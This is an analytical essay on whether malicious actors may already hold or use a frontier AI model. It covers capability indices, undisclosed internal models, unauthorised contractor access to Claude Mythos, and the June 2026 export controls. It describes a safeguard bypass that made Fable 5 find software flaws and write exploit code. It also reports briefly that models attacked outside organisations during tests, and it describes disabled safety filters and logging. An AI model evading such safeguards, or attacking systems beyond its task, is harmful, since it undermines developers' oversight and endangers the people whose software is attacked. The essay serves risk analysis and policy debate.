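# Do malicious actors already hold one of the most capable AI models? How to estimate hidden capabilities from public evidence

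## What it would mean for a malicious actor to hold the third-best model

Large AI models are computer programs that learn from enormous collections of text, code and images. They can write software, work through scientific problems and carry out long tasks on a computer. Researchers call the most capable ones frontier models. At the end of 2026, three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, had the strongest released models. Other American and Chinese firms were some way behind.

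Developers use new models internally before selling them, restrict some to chosen partners and never release others. A state agency or criminal group could also have a model that nobody has announced. Outsiders therefore can't use a leaderboard to determine whether a malicious actor already has the world's third-best model, and have to rely on indirect evidence such as leaks, break-ins, computing power and observed attacks. A malicious actor here means a person, group or state agency that intends to use a model to seriously harm others. People disagree about which governments and companies fit that description.

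Rank matters because defenders rely on a head start. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual skill at finding and exploiting security holes in software. *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company gave it only to a small group of large technology firms so that they could repair their products first. That plan works as long as attackers have nothing comparable. If careful developers hold the two best models, much may depend on who holds the third. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) argued in *AI #197* in December 2026 that AI will crack things nobody expected it to crack, and that the consequences would be worse if the closed models of American firms did not have a large lead. His worry is about the size of the lead, and rank is only a rough guide to that. A third-best model leaves defenders almost no time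 if it trails the leader by a few weeks, but plenty if it trails by two years.

### Who has a model, and who can use it

A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model performs well. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model without the developer's help or knowledge.

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and everyone else sends requests through the developer's service or its partners. All eight November 2026 releases listed in TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) are closed. With an open-weight model, anyone may download the weights. An internal model is one that its developer uses but outsiders cannot. It is undisclosed if the developer has not made its existence or its capabilities public.

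Possessing a model means having its weights, whereas using it only requires being able to send it requests, and the developer can cut off that access. Even the top-ranked model can be unavailable to almost everyone. In June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took first place on a leading index of capability, and ProPakistani reported that Anthropic had meanwhile suspended access to it after a US government directive. Anthropic still possessed the model, but its customers could no longer use it.

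### How to score a model

The index that Fable 5 topped is the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, computes it from many benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems. No single benchmark works for long, because once the best models score near 100% it can no longer tell them apart. Epoch's method gives each model one capability number C, and gives each benchmark a difficulty d and a slope a. The expected score is then a logistic curve:

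expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − d)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should get half the marks. Epoch fits all the numbers together, so a model's capability score can shift a little when new results for other models come in.

Epoch set the scale arbitrarily, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful. When Epoch launched the index, a five-point increase corresponded roughly to a doubling of the length of the tasks a model could complete, measured by how long they take a human.

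Several features of the ECI limit its use for finding hidden models. Epoch requires results on at least four benchmarks, so a model that no outsider has tested normally has no score. The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) lists 159.2 for the restricted Mythos Preview, but that figure comes from Anthropic's own variant of the index and is not on Epoch's scale. A specialised model can also be very good in its own field and still get a low ECI, which is why Epoch keeps a separate index for hacking. Developers can also tune a model to do well on popular tests. Epoch sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models do this more, which would make their models look more capable than they are.

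The scores are also too imprecise to rank models that score close together. Epoch AI put Fable 5 at 162.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.7, but its 90% interval for Fable 5 extends down to 159.3. In a September 2026 copy of Epoch AI's *Models*, the top six scores were 166, 164, 163, 162, 162 and 162, so any of the last four models might have been the third most capable.

### What "third" can mean

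A small example shows how much depends on which models one counts. The names and ECI scores here are invented.

| Model | Invented ECI | Status | Rank among released models | Rank among all models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elm | 172 | internal | none | 1 |
| Alder | 170 | released | 1 | 2 |
| Fir | 169 | internal | none | 3 |
| Birch | 168 | released | 2 | 4 |
| Cedar | 166 | released | 3 | 5 |

The public sees three models and ranks Cedar third, but two internal models are also better, so Cedar is fifth overall. Suppose a criminal group has secretly trained a model that would score 167. It would rank third against the released models but fifth among all models. To be third overall, it would have to beat Fir's 169.

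The answer changes again if we count developers. If Alder's developer also owns Elm, and Birch's developer also owns Fir, then the criminal group ranks third among developers, because only two organisations have anything better. If a malicious actor steals a copy of Alder's weights, it then has the second-best model in existence, but every rank in the table stays the same because the theft adds no new model.

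The size of a model's lead also depends on the field. When Google announced its Gemini 4 Carbon in late October 2026, the model led by more on hacking benchmarks than it did in general. Hindustan Times' *Two weeks, a new AI frontier* gave it 54.8% on ExploitGym, a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, against 42.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A developer can also limit a skill on purpose. The Chinese company Moonshot, in a statement thezvi quoted, described the hacking ability of its Kimi K3.1 Pro as "by design, below what our pipeline can produce". If so, Moonshot could make a better hacking model than the one it offers, and a general ranking of released models wouldn't show it.

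Models also lose their rank quickly. Epoch AI recorded seven leaders between October 2025 and June 2026, and none of the first six led for more than eight weeks. Google's Gemini 3 Pro was the best of 147 models on the day of its release in November 2025. A year later it was 55th of 240, according to Epoch AI's *Gemini 3 Pro*, and its score of 153 was 20 points below the best. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was second at its release in February 2026, and Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.6* lists it as 37th. Someone who stole either model on its release day would have had a top-three model for only weeks.

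### Four claims

"A malicious actor has the third-best model" can therefore mean at least four different things, and evidence for one may have little bearing on another.

- Claim A: a malicious actor has built a distinct model of its own that ranks third among all models, internal ones included.
- Claim B: a malicious actor possesses a copy of a top-three model that somebody else built.
- Claim C: a malicious actor has had use of a top-three model, without necessarily having the weights.
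- Claim D: a malicious actor possesses a model as good as the third-best of some months ago.

If A or B is true, so is D, because a model among the best today is at least as good as the third-best model of last spring. D is therefore at least as probable as either of them. C can be true when the others are false. For example, a fraudster with a stolen password can use a model without possessing one.

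How demanding D is depends on how many months behind the frontier the actor's model may be. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the closed frontier by about four months on average, and a malicious actor can download them like anyone else. D is therefore close to certain if the allowed lag is a year, but nearly as strong a claim as A or B if it is two weeks.

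### The public ranking at the end of 2026

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently of their developers, maintains an index that covers most of the November 2026 releases and uses a different scale from the ECI. The current version, described in October (Artificial Analysis, 2026), gives equal weight to office work, coding, science and general knowledge. In this version, 60% of the score comes from tests that are harder for developers to train models on because the questions or answers are private.

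The order of the models in the table comes from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published on 17 November. The scores for Meta and Moonshot are the late-October figures from Hindustan Times.

| Rank | By model | By developer (best model) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic (above 62) | Anthropic (Claude Fable 5.2) |
| 2 | GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI (62) | OpenAI (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
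| 3 | Gemini 4 Carbon, Google (60) | Google (Gemini 4 Carbon) |
| 4 | Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic (59) | Meta (Muse Wonder, 50) |
| 5 | GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI (57 each) | Moonshot (Kimi K3.1 Pro, 46) |

Gemini 4 Carbon is third in both columns. It leads the next model by one point, but Google leads the next developer by ten. A newcomer that built a model as good as Carbon would have overtaken Meta, Moonshot and xAI, whose Grok 4.7 scored 34. The places below third are less certain, because the October scores predate Qwen4-Max, which Alibaba released on 16 November.

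Unless one counts Anthropic, OpenAI or Google as malicious, no malicious developer has a publicly known model close to third place. Claim A can therefore be true only if someone has an undisclosed model at least as good as Carbon.

The order at the top changes easily. Thezvi pointed out in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Fable 5.2 leads only at its most expensive setting; one step down, it ties with GPT-6.2 Astra at 62. Google released Gemini 4 Neon the day after Artificial Analysis published its ranking. For the last full week of November, ITHome's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) listed Neon third on Arena, a site where users compare anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Two other Google models, Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, were first and second, and Fable 5.2 was eighth. ITHome cautions that these votes measure what users like rather than what a model can do, so the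 Artificial Analysis order is the better guide to dangerous capability.

Even this ranking leaves out some publicly known models. Anthropic sells Fable 5.2 to everyone and a sibling, Claude Mythos 5.2, to organisations it has vetted. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes them as the same underlying model, with strong safeguards on Fable against misuse in hacking and biology. They share one rank if models are ranked by weights, but access to Mythos would be more useful to someone planning an attack. Carbon spent two weeks in a preview that Google limited to cybersecurity professionals, according to International Business Times' *Google Launches Gemini 4 Carbon, Its 'Strongest Model' Yet*. During that time, the public could not use the model at the top of the Artificial Analysis index.

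### Who says that adversaries already have it

David Lindner, chief information security officer of the software security company Contrast Security, made the bluntest public claim. In April 2026, after news that members of a private chat group had got into Mythos Preview without permission, he told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*) that "it's already been breached by China". He offered no evidence of a Chinese break-in, but reasoned that if a random online forum could get in, a capable state must have done so too, especially since thousands of people at some 40 companies probably had access.

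Lindner's argument gives reasonable grounds for suspicion but only weak support for certainty. One of the intruders reportedly worked for an Anthropic contractor, so the group was less random than the argument requires, although a state can also recruit contractors. The group could use the model but, as far as the reports show, never had its weights. If the inference holds, it supports claim C, and it is unclear from the word "breached" whether Lindner meant anything more. It is also disputed whether the Chinese state counts as a malicious actor. Lindner was also unsure how much of the danger of Mythos was real and how much was marketing.

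Other specialists argued that attackers did not need Mythos. Nolan reported that AISLE, an AI security firm, had found several of the same software flaws with models that anyone can download. Charlie Eriksen of Aikido Security called it naive to assume that others could not replicate such results, "if not already, at least very soon". In Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, Bruce Schneier and David Lie saw no reason to believe that Mythos Preview was unique. They complained that Anthropic had published too little for anyone to judge how big an advance it was, with nothing, for instance, on how often the model raised false alarms. These arguments bear on claim D, but none of these people said that a particular malicious actor had a frontier model.

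AISLE's result is also narrow, because its researchers already knew which pieces of code contained the flaws and gave the small models only those pieces. Spencer Whitman of the security firm Gray Swan replied that the hard part is finding a weak point among millions of lines of code and then proving that it can be exploited, and that Anthropic claimed Mythos had done both on its own. According to Emanuel Salmona of Nagomi Security, Anthropic's staff said such abilities would be broadly available in six to 18 months, which means October 2026 at the earliest.

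Late that October, thezvi observed that security testers and well-meaning researchers had carried out most of the important AI-assisted hacks so far, and that major damage had not followed. He expected this to change. The lack of major damage is evidence against a criminal group having a top model, since criminals need to attack to make money. It is much weaker evidence against an intelligence agency having one, since an agency would have good reason to keep such a model secret and use it sparingly.

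## Models that developers use before release: Mythos Preview and Anthropic's Model 2

The best released model is rarely the best model in existence, because developers finish a model weeks or months before they sell it. *Under the Radar*, an analysis by the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, describes how engineers use this time to train the model to refuse harmful requests, cut the cost of running it and improve it on important tasks. Staff can use the model throughout. In 2026 outsiders got an unusually detailed look at two such models from Anthropic: Claude Mythos, which they learned of through an accident, and "Model 2", which Anthropic chose to describe.

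### How the public learned of Mythos

Anthropic's staff had an early version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) cites this date from the model's system card, a long technical document that Anthropic published six weeks later.

The name Claude Mythos became public on 26 March. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities*, reported that Anthropic had left close to 3,000 unpublished files in a publicly searchable data store because its web publishing software made uploads public by default. Two security researchers, Roy Paz of LayerX Security and Alexandre Pauwels of the University of Cambridge, separately found the files, which included a draft announcement. In the draft, Anthropic wrote that it had finished training Mythos, that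 the model belonged to a new tier, Capybara, above its Opus models, and that it was "far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". After Fortune alerted the company, Anthropic closed the data store, blamed human error and confirmed that it was already testing the model with early access customers.

At that point, outsiders had little evidence beyond Anthropic's own claim that the model got "dramatically higher scores" than Claude Opus 4.6 in coding, academic reasoning and cybersecurity. Nolan's article does not include the scores, the model's size or the date training ended.

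Anthropic published the scores on 7 April, when it announced Mythos Preview, gave selected organisations access and released its *System Card* (2026) for the model. According to Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, the company credited the improvement to human research rather than to help from earlier AI models, but considered the details too sensitive to publish. Nine days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 and conceded that this model was weaker than Mythos, as Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026).

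The leak revealed Mythos after 30 days of internal use. Without the leak, Mythos would have stayed secret for only 12 more days, or six weeks in total.

### Model 2

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report, one of its periodic assessments of the dangers its models pose. The report described two internal models, labelled Model 1 and Model 2. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Model 1 is broadly similar to Mythos Preview and to Mythos 5, which followed in June. Anthropic called Model 2 a "noticeable improvement on Mythos 5" for many internal tasks, though a smaller step than Mythos Preview had been. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported that staff use Model 2 heavily to write software, generate training data and automate other engineering tasks.

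Anthropic has no plans to release Model 2. The company told Axios that the model is one of many exploratory versions it trains but never intends to release (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*).

How much Model 2 improved on Mythos 5 depends heavily on the measure. On Anthropic's variant of the ECI, Model 2 scored 1.5 points higher, which thezvi equates to about a month of progress. On a test of internal research work, it scored 62.8% against Mythos 5's 50.3%. The test appears to be CoBench, which Anthropic explains in its *System Card* (2026) for two later models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. The model receives a snapshot of the company's code, logs and internal messages from a past date, and has to find the cause of a problem that Anthropic's engineers solved. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score at least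 85%.

Thezvi guesses that Anthropic did not give Model 2 a full set of general skills because it was meant for internal work, and that the index therefore understates the model's capabilities. That is plausible, but if so, some of the model's advantage might be worth little outside Anthropic. The research test also produced an odd result, with Mythos Preview scoring 54.8%, higher than its successor, Mythos 5.

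Thezvi also says Model 2 was probably the best model in the world at the time. Nobody could check that without knowing which models OpenAI and Google were using internally. He can only guess why Anthropic won't release it. It may be too specialised, too dangerous or too useful to competitors. He found it odd that Anthropic left hacking out of the risk report's core threats. Hacking is the ability that matters most if a hostile state or a criminal group gets hold of such a model.

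In general ability, Model 2 probably wasn't far ahead of what customers could use seven weeks after 15 July, the date up to which the risk report covers Anthropic's models. On 1 September, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which it said were distinct from Models 1 and 2. They scored 161.98 on the company's general index, 2.5 points above Mythos 5, which was a larger lead than Model 2's. The comparison is rough, because the 95% interval runs from 158.2 to 169.0 and Anthropic recalculates every score when it adds new models.

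### How long models stay inside

Several other models have a documented wait before release. Buck and Anders give dates for OpenAI's GPT-4 and o1 in *How useful is the information you get*, a post from the AI safety group Redwood Research. They measure GPT-4's wait from the end of pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Delaney and colleagues give a second figure for GPT-4 and one for GPT-5, and the America First Policy Institute covers o3. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025) mentions an OpenAI model that had reached gold-medal level at the leading mathematics olympiad.

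| Model | Start of the interval | End of the interval | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | end of pretraining | public release, March 2023 | about 7 months |
| GPT-4 | start of internal use and safety testing | public release, March 2023 | about 6 months |
| o1 | first reports of "Q*", November 2023 | public release, September 2024 | about 10 months |
| o3 | announcement, December 2024 | public release | 4 months |
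| GPT-5 | outside testers get access | public release, August 2025 | 3 weeks (a minimum) |
| Olympiad model | known by August 2025 | still unreleased that month | "months" expected |
| Mythos Preview | internal use, 24 February 2026 | limited release, 7 April 2026 | 6 weeks |
| Mythos Preview | internal use, 24 February 2026 | general release | none; a new model followed in June |
| Model 2 | in existence by 15 July 2026 | no release planned | open |

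These three periods aren't comparable enough to average. Press reports used the name Q* for an early version of the work behind o1, and OpenAI may have changed a great deal in the ten months before it had a product. The public knew o3 existed during its four months but couldn't use it. GPT-5's three weeks cover only the time that METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had access, so OpenAI's staff may have used it for longer.

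GPT-4 and Mythos Preview allow the fairest comparison, since the delay before release is measured from internal use for both. It was about six months for GPT-4 and six weeks for Mythos Preview. Early access customers had Mythos Preview sooner than that, by 26 March. The general public had to wait much longer, until June, and never got Mythos Preview itself, because Anthropic (2026) describes the June release as a new model in two configurations, Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

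GPT-4 and o1 are history by now. OpenAI had a larger lead over its rivals then and could afford to wait.

### Estimates of the current lead

The America First Policy Institute estimated that undisclosed models at the top companies were about two months ahead of the public frontier in early 2026. It gave no method, so the estimate is best read as an informed opinion.

Readers could easily mistake Redwood's figure of 2.5 months for an estimate of the same thing. Buck, the post's first author, imagined either taking a job at a frontier company, where he would see everything its employees normally see, or having a crystal ball that showed him what he would know anyway some months later. He estimated that the ball would have to see 2.5 months ahead to be as useful to him as the job in making AI go well. Company staff he asked gave a similar median answer, though he would have liked a proper survey.

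His figure therefore covers much more than capability. Buck and Anders thought the most valuable inside information was about safety: how companies train models to behave, what goes wrong and how they prevent misuse. They ranked knowledge of unreleased models second. They doubted that insiders still learn about capabilities much earlier than everyone else, which suggests that insiders' lead in knowledge of capabilities alone is less than 2.5 months. But Buck is a well-connected researcher who hears industry gossip, and someone who relies on press releases would be further behind than he is.

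Competition is the main reason to expect short waits before release. A company that withholds its best model loses customers to rivals that release theirs, and Buck and Anders doubt that OpenAI could now withhold a leading model for seven months, as it did with GPT-4. GPT-5's three weeks of outside testing would fit that view if OpenAI's internal use was similarly brief.

Restricted releases can let a developer earn some money and goodwill from a model while delaying its public release. Anthropic gave Mythos only to vetted defenders, and OpenAI does the same through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme. The America First Policy Institute concludes that the gap between internal and public models is probably widening. That seems right for hacking, where developers have the strongest reason to hold back, but less certain for office work or general knowledge.

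Automated research could further lengthen the wait before release. If a model makes its developer's researchers much faster, selling it gives competitors the same advantage. AI Frontiers made this argument in August 2025, and Delaney and colleagues repeated it in April 2026. Anthropic uses Model 2 heavily for engineering and doesn't sell it, which is consistent with this argument, but equally consistent with the company's own explanation that Model 2 was an exploratory version.

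The evidence so far is mixed on whether AI speeds up research enough to change companies' release decisions. According to Forecasting AI Futures, Anthropic's technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. But the company estimated that it sped up overall progress by less than a factor of two, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In September, Anthropic saw no sustained doubling of its pace that it could attribute to AI, though it said its indicators would be slow to reflect a very recent change.

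### From months to capability

Before Mythos, Anthropic's models gained about 15.5 points a year on the company's variant of the ECI. At a round 15 points a year, the conversion is

lead in points = 15 × (lead in months ÷ 12)

At that rate, two months of progress adds 2.5 points, and Redwood's 2.5 months adds about 3. GPT-4's seven months would add about 9 points at today's pace, though progress was slower when OpenAI was holding GPT-4 back.

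A three-point difference in score can easily change a model's ranking. In the September 2026 copy of Epoch AI's list, the three best released models scored 166, 164 and 163. If they had come from three different developers, each with an internal model three points better, those internal models would score 169, 167 and 166, and a newcomer would need about 166 rather than 163 to be third overall. If one of the developers had two or three strong internal models, as Anthropic did in July, the newcomer could need an even higher score.

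This makes claim A, that a malicious actor has built the third-best model itself, harder to satisfy than it appears from the public ranking. It also makes theft more rewarding, because a stolen internal model stays near the top for longer than one stolen on its release day. Internal models also matter for claim C, which requires only use. Delaney and colleagues note that employees may work with versions that lack the usual safety filters, so an employee secretly working for a hostile government could have a better and more compliant model than any customer. The America First Policy Institute considers this a serious danger and cites the large share of foreign nationals among researchers. But nationality is very weak evidence of intent, and the institute cites no case in which an employee misused an internal model.

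Assuming a constant rate can also produce large errors, because models improve in steps. Forecasting AI Futures estimated from Anthropic's chart that Opus 4.6 scored about 153 and Mythos Preview about 161, two months apart. The trend would have predicted a gain of 2.5 points in that time, but the actual gain was about 8, or closer to 6 using the 159.2 that the AI Benchmark Digest lists for Mythos Preview. An estimate of Anthropic's in-house capabilities made with the formula in March 2026 would have been far too low.

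Forecasting AI Futures suspected that Mythos was an outlier and noted that Opus 4.7 was back on the old trend. In September, Anthropic similarly described Mythos Preview as a one-time jump, after which models improved at the usual rate from the higher level. A sensible estimate of a leading developer's hidden lead is therefore about three points most of the time, with a small but real chance of eight.

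### The models missing from the table

The table includes only models that somebody eventually disclosed. Suppose a developer starts using ten models internally in a year, releases seven after two months each and never releases the other three. Someone who collected release dates would find a two-month wait for every model they knew about and would never learn of the other three.

Model 2 was nearly such a case, because outsiders would have had little reason to suspect it existed if Anthropic had not written about it. The company's remark about "many different exploratory versions" implies that there are others. Most of those are probably failed or minor experiments, but some may have been more capable than every model on sale. Those are the ones that matter here, and nobody outside the companies knows how many there have been.

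The table also has a bias in the opposite direction, and probably overstates the usual wait for models that do come out. Writers often cite GPT-4 and o1 because OpenAI held them back for so long, and they are less likely to mention a model that goes on sale three weeks after its developer finishes it.

The public learned of Q* from press reports, of Mythos from a badly configured website and of Model 2 from a report that Anthropic published under its own safety policy. According to SiliconANGLE, when Anthropic admitted that its models had attacked outside organisations during tests, it also said that one of those models was unreleased. Each of these disclosures depended on a company having talkative staff, attention from journalists or a habit of publishing. A military laboratory, or a company that has never released a model, may have none of these.

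### What governments can see

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. According to the America First Policy Institute, it sets up a voluntary scheme in which agencies including the National Security Agency use classified tests to decide which models have notable hacking abilities. Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to other trusted partners.

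The scheme covers models that a developer plans to give to outsiders, so the institute reads it as missing models that stay in-house, which would include Model 2. The order provides for officials and developers to work out together whether models "under development" qualify, but the institute considers it unclear whether the government could test them at that stage. The government's export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 that June had a similar gap, since they named those two models but not their successors.

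California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, and to report on those risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months or on another reasonable schedule. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, has almost the same text. The position in Europe is less clear. Companies that have signed the EU's code of practice must describe how they have used a model, including to develop other models, but the AI Act doesn't specify whether it covers purely internal use. Delaney and colleagues note that the two state laws set no minimum standard for developers' plans and give developers a lot of freedom over what to report.

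Quarterly reports can also miss the whole period between a model's first internal use and its announcement, which lasted six weeks for Mythos Preview. Anthropic's own risk reports come every three to six months, and the August one was a month out of date when it appeared. A model that staff began using on 16 July could have been missing from these reports until at least November.

Outsiders also can't check much in these reports. Anthropic blacked out many of its measures of research acceleration in the public version of the August report. METR reviewed the February edition and concluded in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's finding of very low risk based on the original report alone. The review also took into account evidence that had appeared since. Testing a model gives a better view than reading about it, but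 when METR tested Mythos 5.1, Anthropic was about to release it. METR had ten business days with the model and scores from 212 benchmarks, and judged it likely to be more capable than any public model.

Several groups want developers to disclose more. The America First Policy Institute offers the government three options:

- It could interpret the existing order to cover internal models.
- It could require companies to hand over a model as soon as it equals or beats the best they have.
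- It could ask for regular reports, perhaps monthly, with benchmark scores and the amount of computing power that internal models use.

AI Frontiers argued that the government should require companies to reveal more about their most capable internal models, including how they use them and plan to protect them, and that this need not burden the industry much. It also suggested that the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already tests models before release, could start testing earlier in development. Delaney and colleagues propose that companies write a risk report whenever they start using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally.

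Publishing everything would have drawbacks. A detailed account of how a company guards against disloyal staff would help those staff, so Delaney and colleagues would give that part only to regulators, in confidence. A foreign intelligence service could also use news of an unusually strong internal model to decide which company to target. A rule that applied to every new best internal model might cover many short-lived experiments at a company that trains as many models as Anthropic does. Monthly scores would be less work, but officials would have to trust the company's own tests, and they would learn nothing from American disclosure rules about a model that a foreign government had built for itself.

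## Outsiders who gained use of a restricted model: Mythos in April and June 2026

On 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and its release to about 50 organisations, a handful of people were already using the model without permission. In June, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign user of the model's successors because it feared that foreign military intelligence would exploit them. These two episodes bear most directly on claim C, that a malicious actor has been able to use a top-three model.

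### The Discord group

Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) made the intruders' access public two weeks after the announcement. Bloomberg relied on documents and an anonymous person familiar with the matter. According to The Next Web, the group also provided screenshots and a live demonstration. This is good evidence that they had access, but the evidence for what they did with it is mostly their own account.

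They belonged to a private channel on Discord, a chat service, whose members look for information about unreleased AI models. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that one member worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. The group tried several ways in, according to Security Boulevard's *Unauthorized Users Reportedly Gain Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model*. It succeeded by combining the contractor's existing access with an educated guess about where Anthropic hosted the model. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that the guess drew on information hackers had earlier taken from Mercor, an AI training company.

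One member told Bloomberg that the group was "interested in playing around with new models, not wreaking havoc with them". The group used Mythos regularly, but for jobs such as building simple websites. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* says they limited themselves to such jobs so that Anthropic wouldn't notice them. Both explanations may be true. If the member's account is honest, the group weren't malicious actors, and the episode shows only that claim C could easily have been true.

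At the time, Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment. It said it had no evidence that the activity had spread beyond the vendor or affected its own systems.

### What Anthropic found

Anthropic's August risk report, summarised in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, described what is very probably the same incident. After an outside tip in April, Anthropic found that a few contractors at data-labelling vendors, whose workers rate and correct models' answers, had exploited a flaw to get a key to its service and then used models outside their assigned work. The route was open for several weeks, and it gave access to Mythos Preview for about two of them. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning of it. It found that nobody had taken weights, reached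 customer data or breached the company's core networks.

The month, the model, the vendors and the two weeks all match the Discord story, but the press reports mention one contractor working with outsiders, while Anthropic found a few.

Anthropic responded quickly, which is reassuring, but it learned of the problem from someone else. Mythos Preview was also running without the filters that block help with biological weapons, so these users had a less guarded model than the company intended to give the public.

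The same report revealed a much larger gap. From May 2025 to April 2026, those filters did not run on any traffic through the platforms Anthropic uses to collect human feedback. About 50,000 people had access and produced some 133 million exchanges. Vendors had vetted these people, but Anthropic admitted that many vendors could not have screened out even the less sophisticated would-be weapon makers it worries about. It thought a hostile person could probably have got a job at one of these vendors.

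Anthropic later used Claude Sonnet 5 to search every message people sent during those eleven months for harmful biology. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from safety tests. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Because the search covered only harmful biology, it could easily have missed a spy who used the access to write hacking tools.

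### The June export controls

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to vetted partners. Amazon researchers soon found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws that its safeguards should have stopped it from discussing. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with senior officials on 11 June.

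The next day, the Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. A source familiar with the company told Nolan that it had 90 minutes to do so.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave the official reason in his letter to Anthropic. Officials feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to a Reuters report on the letter carried by Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Because this was a claim about risk, Lutnick did not need to show that such users had already deployed them.

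Nolan also reported a stronger claim from the news site Semafor, whose unnamed sources said the government suspected that a group linked to China had already used the bypass. Semafor could not establish the basis for the suspicion. Anthropic replied that the White House had never raised Chinese access to Mythos with it, and that it bans use of its products from within China. On 18 June, members of Congress asked for the factual basis of the military-intelligence finding (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls*, 2026). S&P Global (2026) reported that Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee in July that the decision had not gone through an interagency review and had not needed one. Governments often can't publish intelligence, so an anonymously sourced suspicion without public evidence still deserves a little weight.

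Anthropic first objected, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), that the bypass was narrow and had uncovered only minor, known flaws. It later tested other models on the same material and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws, and that every model it tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit. If so, a foreign agency that used this bypass gained nothing it couldn't have got from other models.

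Anthropic had a commercial interest in that conclusion, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting its position. White House adviser David Sacks criticized the company's conduct, saying the administration had asked chief executive Dario Amodei to fix the bypass or withdraw the model and that Amodei had refused.

The government lifted the controls in stages. On 26 June it exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the controls on Mythos 5 only. By 30 June Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, and Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls. He cited a new evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 returned the next day.

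### Use and possession in practice

The June order treated using a model much like possessing it. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that this was unusual, because an earlier rule on AI exports had covered model weights and the department had advised since 2009 that using cloud software remotely is not an export. Use and possession differ a great deal for someone planning an attack.

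| | Use through the developer's service | Possession of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Ending it | The developer can cut off one user or everyone | The developer cannot recall a copy |
| Records | The developer can store and search requests | The developer sees nothing |
| Safeguards | Filters may block requests, and the user cannot alter the weights | The holder can remove filters and retrain the model to refuse less |
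| Volume | The developer can set limits | Only the holder's chips set a limit |
| Newer models | The same access may reach them | The copy stays as it was |

The developer's advantages help only if it uses them properly. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate bypasses, but the setting that switched off the biological filters on its feedback platforms also switched off the logging meant to flag suspicious exchanges for reviewers. Amazon's test showed that filters can stop only what they detect.

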